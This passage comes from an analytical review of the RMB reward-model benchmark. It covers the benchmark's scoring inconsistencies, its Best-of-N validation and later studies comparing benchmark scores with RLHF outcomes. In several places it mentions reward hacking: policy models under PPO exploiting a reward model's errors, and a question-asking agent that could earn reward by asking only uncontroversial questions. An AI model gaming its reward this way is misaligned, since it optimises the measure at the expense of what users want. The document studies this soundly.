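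### The Skywork scores

The two tests rank the 19 models very similarly on helpfulness, with a Spearman correlation of 0.931. On harmlessness the correlation is only 0.651. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that developers need to advance both goals together.

The lower figure is mostly due to the apparent copying error in the pairwise scores of Skywork's two generative judges. Without these two judges, the correlation on harmlessness rises to about 0.91.

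The same error undermines a remark in the paper's appendix. Zhou and colleagues write there that the two judges do better on lists than on pairs, and they offer this as evidence of generative models' potential. In the breakdown by type of harm, however, both judges do better on pairs in all 12 scenarios. The judges' pairwise helpfulness scores on the leaderboard, 75.3% and 72.5%, also look wrong, because the breakdown by task averages 79.1% and 75.9%. Some of the paper's analysis may have used different figures, since the leaderboard gives an average harmlessness drop of 19.3 points for generative judges, while the paper reports 22.2.

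### Testing the prediction

To find out whether RMB predicts alignment, Zhou and colleagues ran Best-of-N sampling with discriminative reward models and graded the results on outside benchmarks. The experiment had four steps:

1. For each prompt in an outside benchmark, a policy model wrote five answers. In some runs, five small language models wrote one answer each.
2. Each reward model scored the five answers and kept the top one.
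3. The outside benchmark graded the kept answers, which gave a ranking of the reward models by alignment performance.
4. The Spearman correlation compared this ranking with the reward models' rankings on RMB's lists, on RMB's pairs and on RewardBench.

The outside benchmarks were MixEval, which combines 18 sets of questions with known answers; MixEval-Hard, its harder subset; Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests; and AdvBench, which tests safety against adversarial attacks. Each had three sources of answers. Large models (DeepSeek-V2.5, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Large) answered MixEval-Hard and Arena-Hard. Two small models (Yi-1.5 6B and ChatGLM3 6B) and the group of five answered MixEval and AdvBench. Matching the models to the difficulty of the questions kept the answers different enough to tell apart.

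Zhou and colleagues report that RMB scores correlated positively with alignment performance across benchmarks and policy models. They also report that Best-of-N tests generally predicted this performance better than pairwise tests, and that RewardBench predicted it poorly. They show the correlations as bars without printed values, on a scale from −0.3 to 0.6 in the summary chart and from −0.4 to 0.8 in the detailed one.

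The paper does not state how many reward models it used, but the leaderboard has only eight discriminative ones. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, which is above the top of the summary chart's scale. Also, the 12 combinations of benchmark and answer source reuse the same reward models, so a consistent pattern across them is weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be.

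### Lists against pairs among eight models

The claim that lists predict better than pairs has a further problem. The table ranks the eight discriminative models by their leaderboard scores.

| Reward model | Helpfulness, lists | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Skywork 8B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
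| InternLM2 7B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Starling 34B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Skywork 27B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Tulu 13B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

On each goal, the two tests differ only in the order of two neighbouring models. Suppose those two finish in places $a$ and $b$ on an outside benchmark. Swapping them changes the sum of squared rank differences by $2|a-b|$, and so changes the correlation by

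$$\frac{6 \times 2|a-b|}{8(8^2-1)} = \frac{|a-b|}{42}$$

This is at most 0.17, when one of the two models finishes first and the other last, and 0.02 when they finish next to each other. On helpfulness, the swap depends on Skywork 8B's lead of 0.1 points, or about two lists out of 2,109. If the experiment used these eight models and their leaderboard scores, it could hardly show that lists predict alignment better than pairs.

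RMB's pairs and lists rank these models almost identically, so its lead over RewardBench must come mainly from its prompts, answers and labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier tests may predict alignment badly: their narrow range of data and their pairwise format. The results fit the first explanation much better than the second.

The comparison may also be unfair to RewardBench, because the group chose its discriminative models partly for their high ranks on RewardBench's leaderboard. The remaining differences among models selected for high scores are small and predict less, a disadvantage RMB did not have.

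### Other limits of the experiment

Best-of-N sampling was the only alignment method in the experiment, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, explaining that reinforcement learning is slow and unstable. But the choice favours a test modelled on Best-of-N sampling, and it optimises only weakly against the reward model. Picking the best of five answers moves a policy model's output by a KL divergence of at most $\ln 5 - 4/5 \approx 0.81$. PPO can move it much further, to answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, as happened in the Fudan group's earlier experiments. In a later test that trained language models with DPO, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* found that a reward model's accuracy was the best predictor of how well people liked the result.

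The experiment also left out generative reward models, because Zhou and colleagues were concerned that relying on so much AI feedback would compound its biases. It therefore did not test whether the high RMB scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correspond to better alignment performance.

The group did not mix answers from several large models, because the reward models tended to favour one model's answers whatever the prompt. The same bias could raise scores on RMB itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer is the chosen one in 1,393 (87%) of the 1,595 helpfulness pairs that include one. A reward model that had only learned to favour Gemini's style would do well on these pairs, but that bias would not help it in ordinary Best-of-N sampling, where all the answers come from one model.

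### Voting on doubtful pairs

About a quarter of RMB's labels differ from human annotators' judgments, so Zhou and colleagues tried to give doubtful pairs less influence. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B each compared the two answers in every helpfulness pair ten times. The pair's confidence, $c$, is the share of those 20 votes that went to the more popular answer. In the new pairwise score, a reward model gets $c$ for a correct verdict and $1-c$ for a wrong one. A Best-of-N list's weight is the product of the confidences of its comparisons.

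The votes tracked how hard a pair was to judge. Human annotators agreed on 66% of pairs with a confidence below 0.7 and on 79% of those above 0.9. Confidence also rose with the gap between GPT-4-turbo's scores for the two answers. The highest confidence band included 64% of pairs half a point apart and 91% of pairs two points apart.

Even so, the new scores did not predict alignment any better. This is unsurprising for the lists, because the Spearman correlation depends only on the models' order. Weighting raised the eight discriminative models' scores by 1.3 to 3.4 points, but the only change in their order was that Skywork 8B and InternLM2 7B swapped places. On pairs the order changed more, with ArmoRM falling from second place to fifth, but this did not improve the predictions either.

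Zhou and colleagues suspect that voting made the test easier, and the higher scores are consistent with this. In the January 2024 report, the Fudan group used the votes of ten reward models to find training labels that were probably wrong. Here, low confidence could mean a wrong label or a correct label on a difficult pair. Giving both kinds less weight reduces some noise, but it also reduces the influence of some of the comparisons that best separate a strong reward model from an average one.

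## How others tested and criticised RMB, and what Zhou studied next

Three other research groups tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the chatbot it helps to train. They ran the full training that Zhou and colleagues had replaced with Best-of-N sampling. None of them tested RMB itself, so their results are relevant only to its design, especially the claim that testing reward models on lists of responses predicts alignment better than testing them on pairs.

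### Nine chatbots and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, let the public judge the results. Theirs is the full study behind LMArena's finding that accuracy is the best predictor. It had four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open chatbot, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Nine reward models scored the answers. Each model's top answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one.
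3. DPO trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs.
4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the copies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

The finished chatbots scored between 1172 and 1216 on the Arena's scale, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The original Llama scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced a chatbot no better than the original, although all nine were popular and had high RewardBench scores. Among these nine, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse chatbots, which supports Zhou and colleagues' criticism of that benchmark.

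Frick and colleagues then looked for a test that takes little compute and would have predicted the votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs labelled by Arena users, and pairwise accuracy on this part was the best predictor. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they gave most weight to the categories in which a reward model did worst. They suggest that a language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak during training. If so, RMB's average scores matter less than its breakdown by scenario, which shows that some reward models did no better than chance on erotica.

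The other part allows a fairer comparison of lists and pairs. It has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 answers from one language model. On this data, pairwise accuracy predicted the votes better than the quality of the answer a reward model picked from all 32. This is evidence against the Best-of-N argument, but it comes from only nine reward models, and Frick and colleagues caution that list measures may be more useful for methods that optimise more strongly against the reward model than DPO does.

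Five of the nine reward models are also on RMB's leaderboard.

| Reward model | RMB overall (%) | Arena score of the resulting chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 69.3 | 1176 |
| InternLM2 7B | 67.1 | 1204 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 64.6 | 1189 |
| InternLM2 20B | 62.9 | 1173 |
| Skywork 27B | 60.2 | 1173 |

The two reward models with the lowest RMB scores also produced the two lowest-rated chatbots. But Skywork 8B, which RMB ranks first of the five, produced a chatbot that rated no higher than those two, within the margin of error. This is weak support for RMB, though it comes from human votes on chatbots trained with the reward models.

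### Ten reward models with known errors

Human preferences are hard to measure exactly, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, replaced them with a reward model. They trained ten versions of it, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. They then treated each version in turn as the true standard and the other nine as flawed copies, which gave 90 pairs.

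For each combination they measured how often the flawed reward model agreed with the standard on RewardBench's pairs. They also measured how much of the possible improvement a policy model achieved under the flawed reward model's guidance:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average score that the standard gives a policy model's answers. The starting model is $\pi_0$, $\pi$ is the model optimised with the flawed reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the one optimised with the standard. If optimising with the standard raises the score by 2 points and optimising with the flawed reward model raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75.

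Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.753 with this outcome under Best-of-N sampling and 0.610 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different outcomes. Wen and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which the policy model exploits the reward model's errors. They say accuracy does not measure how exploitable those errors are.

They also compared ways of scoring the reward models when each prompt has more than two answers. The table gives the correlation of three of these scores with the outcome.

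| Score | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Best of five | 0.666 | 0.670 |

Using five answers helps a little, and with five, picking the best one predicts the outcome about as well as accuracy does. All these differences are within the experiment's random variation. RMB's pairwise test already has nearly five helpfulness pairs per prompt, so it probably has most of this advantage without lists.

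The quality of the answers in the test mattered more. The most informative pairs set a middling answer against a poor one for Best-of-N sampling, and a very good answer against a middling one for PPO, probably because PPO pushes the policy model towards answers that score higher. An answer can win an RMB list by beating just two others, so many winners may be only middling. Lists with middling winners would suit Best-of-N sampling better than PPO.

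Two other results support RMB's design, the first of which concerns its many scenarios. Under Best-of-N sampling, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, while the correlation for other categories was at most 0.34. A test therefore needs to cover the tasks a developer cares about. Under PPO, however, even accuracy on mathematics pairs hardly predicted the outcome on mathematics prompts (a correlation of 0.145).

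The second concerns RMB's use of answers from 14 language models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that accuracy can mislead if the test's answers differ greatly from those the policy model writes during training. Wen and colleagues tested pairs of answers written entirely by their policy model and found no consistent benefit. Compared with RewardBench's mixed answers, the correlation was lower under Best-of-N sampling (0.644 against 0.753) and slightly higher under PPO (0.648 against 0.610).

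A large limitation of these experiments is that the standard and its flawed copies share a base model and differ only in how many training labels were flipped. Real reward models differ from people in many other ways.

### Good for Best-of-N, poor for PPO

*RewardBench 2*, from Ai2, presents the largest test of the three. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. To check whether benchmark scores predict results elsewhere, the Ai2 researchers had 113 reward models each pick from 16 answers to questions in seven outside tests. The Pearson correlation between the benchmark scores and those results, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, was 0.87.

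They then used 17 reward models to train Ai2's Tulu 3 8B with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched Tulu 3 8B.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Result with Best-of-N | Result with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones, built on Tulu and trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
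| Three poor ones, also built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu but trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Benchmark scores separated poor reward models from good ones but did not show which good ones worked best for PPO. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The highest scorer, built on Llama, gave the best result in Best-of-N sampling but raised Tulu's average by only 0.4 points under PPO. The Ai2 researchers advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using that reward model directly.

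The published scores for these 17 reward models can also be used to compare the list-based benchmark with the original pairwise RewardBench. The Spearman correlation with Best-of-N results is 0.79 for the list-based benchmark and 0.73 for RewardBench. With PPO results, the correlations are −0.04 and −0.07. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, so the slightly higher correlation with Best-of-N results may not be due to the list format.

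These results limit what RMB's validation can show. It used only Best-of-N sampling, and most reasonable benchmarks seem to predict performance well under that method. In reinforcement learning, the match between the reward model and the policy model can matter more than the benchmark score, and RMB's lists and pairs don't measure that match.

### Does RMB favour GPT-4?

The most direct criticism of RMB comes from Zhilin Wang (2025), who praises its choice of prompts in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* but objects that GPT-4 alone decided which answers were better. A reward model trained on GPT-4's judgements could then score well by sharing GPT-4's stylistic biases. Wang points out that GPT-4o ranks first on the leaderboard and that the best discriminative model, Starling, was trained on a dataset labelled by GPT-4. Wang also notes that outside tests such as Arena-Hard, which Zhou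 and colleagues used to validate RMB, rely on a GPT-4 judge too and so share the bias.

The helpfulness scores do not fit this explanation well. GPT-4o ranked seventh of 19 on helpfulness lists, behind models from Anthropic, Mistral, Meta and Alibaba, among others, and Starling ranked fifth of the eight discriminative models. In the golden-set check, Claude 3 Opus agreed with people on helpfulness about as often as GPT-4-turbo did, so the labels do not seem to reflect a preference specific to GPT-4.

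Frick and colleagues' human votes offer a further check on Wang's criticism, because no language model labelled them. GPT-4o agreed with the voters slightly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did (67.7% against 67.3%), whereas RMB puts Claude ahead on helpfulness. Starling agreed with the voters 62.9% of the time, more than any of the six other discriminative models on both leaderboards. RMB therefore ranks both GPT-4o and Starling lower on helpfulness than the human voters do, the opposite of what one would expect if Wang were right. However, four of the study's nine authors, including Frick, also helped to create the Starling models.

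The criticism is harder to dismiss on harmlessness, where GPT-4o and Starling took the top two places on lists. Frick and colleagues removed harmful conversations from their data, so their votes can't be used to test the criticism here. On the golden set, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people much more often than Claude 3 Opus did, perhaps because it is the better judge of harm. But a preference for a certain style would matter most in disputed pairs, which the golden set leaves out. A better test would be to relabel the harmlessness pairs with a different judge and check whether GPT-4o and Starling keep their places.

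Wang's point about the outside tests applies to Arena-Hard but much less to MixEval, which has reference answers. Zhou and colleagues used the free-form version of MixEval-Hard, so a grader still has to decide whether each answer matches the reference. A language model grading these answers could make mistakes, but it has less room to reward style than a judge choosing between two essays.

*RewardBench 2* relies mainly on answers that are clearly right or wrong, rather than on judgments of overall quality. It still uses language models to label factual accuracy, but requires GPT-4o and Claude to agree, which removed about 30% of the items. RMB could add the same requirement, but it would lose many of its closest comparisons.

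Even if a test's labels are right, a reward model can score well by favouring length or formatting when the better answers also tend to be longer or have more headings and bullet points. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a separate benchmark from RMB, controls for this. One model writes both answers in a pair, and the worse answer contains a deliberate error, sometimes a single changed word. Each answer comes in a short version, a long version and a long version with formatting, so the test can compare a short correct answer with a long, well-formatted wrong one. The best reward model in the paper scored about 70% overall and 55% on the hardest comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. RMB has no such control, and its answers come from models with very different styles. Wang recommends RM-Bench as the best general test.

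### Later use of RMB

Researchers were still reporting RMB scores in 2026, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* by Wang, He and colleagues. Comparing these scores requires knowing which average a paper reports. GPT-4o's 73.8% is the average of its list and pairwise scores, but its pairwise scores alone average about 81.5%. A new reward model with 81% would be well ahead of GPT-4o if that were its combined average, but about level if it were its pairwise average.

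Other benchmark developers have used the same method of validation. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a test in which 20 reward models each choose from 16 answers, and uses a Spearman correlation to compare the results with benchmark scores. With 20 models, a correlation needs to be about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.74 for the eight that RMB's experiment probably used. CheemsBench, a Chinese-language counterpart to RMB, uses human labels.

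### Asking users before the work starts

Zhou's next first-author paper on human oversight, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), deals with tasks whose results users cannot easily judge. It studies people who ask an AI system to build software from a short description, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". These users may not know what to specify and may be unable to check the finished code. RLHF depends on people comparing or rating outputs, which is hard for such users when they are not experts. Zhou and colleagues cite RMB when they make this point, but they do not present the new work as a sequel to it.

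Their alternative is to find out what the user wants before the system starts building:

1. An AI agent breaks the request into a tree of smaller decisions under five headings, such as core functions and user experience.
2. At each end point of the tree, the agent asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know".
3. The agent summarises the replies, adds them to a record of the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree.
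4. When no decisions remain, a language model turns the record into a requirements document for the software.

The user still compares options, as an annotator does with a preference pair, but each comparison is small and comes before the system has chosen a design.

To test this, the group used language models to write requirements documents for real websites and treated each document as a user's hidden wishes. The language model DeepSeek-R1 simulated the user. It was given these wishes but began with only a short request. Another language model then counted how many hidden requirements appeared in the final document. The table gives the share of requirements included across 37 test cases.

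| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's increase from 0.359 with ordinary conversation to 0.554 with the tree. Ordinary conversation was an unusually weak baseline for Gemini, which did better when it asked no questions. The tree's gain over asking no questions was 19%. With Claude, the tree improved on ordinary conversation by 9% and on the coding tool by less than 4%.

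Some of the overall scores are also inconsistent with the scores for the document's five parts. With GPT-5, the overall gain over ordinary conversation is 0.167, but the largest gain in any one part is 0.128. An average gain should not exceed the largest individual gain, so at least one overall score is probably wrong. Averaging Gemini's scores for the five parts directly gives 0.403 for conversation and 0.528 for the tree, a gain of 31%, which is smaller than the headline gain.

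Evidence from people is limited. One hired non-expert used the system on ten cases, and the documents came closer to the intended requirements as the person answered more questions. The group had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents. A language-model judge rated these sites as meeting 66% of the requirements, compared with 34% for sites built without the questions. Human judges also favoured the tree.

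The group then trained a smaller agent to ask better questions, using the user's reactions as the reward. Each "don't care" reply lowered the agent's reward, so no separate reward model had to judge the finished document. This training raised the average score only slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding a reward for how well the document matched the hidden requirements raised it to 0.559. User reactions are available during ordinary use, but an agent could also earn that reward by asking only about things almost everyone cares about. The document-matching reward requires an evaluator who already knows what the user wants, which is what the questions are meant to uncover.
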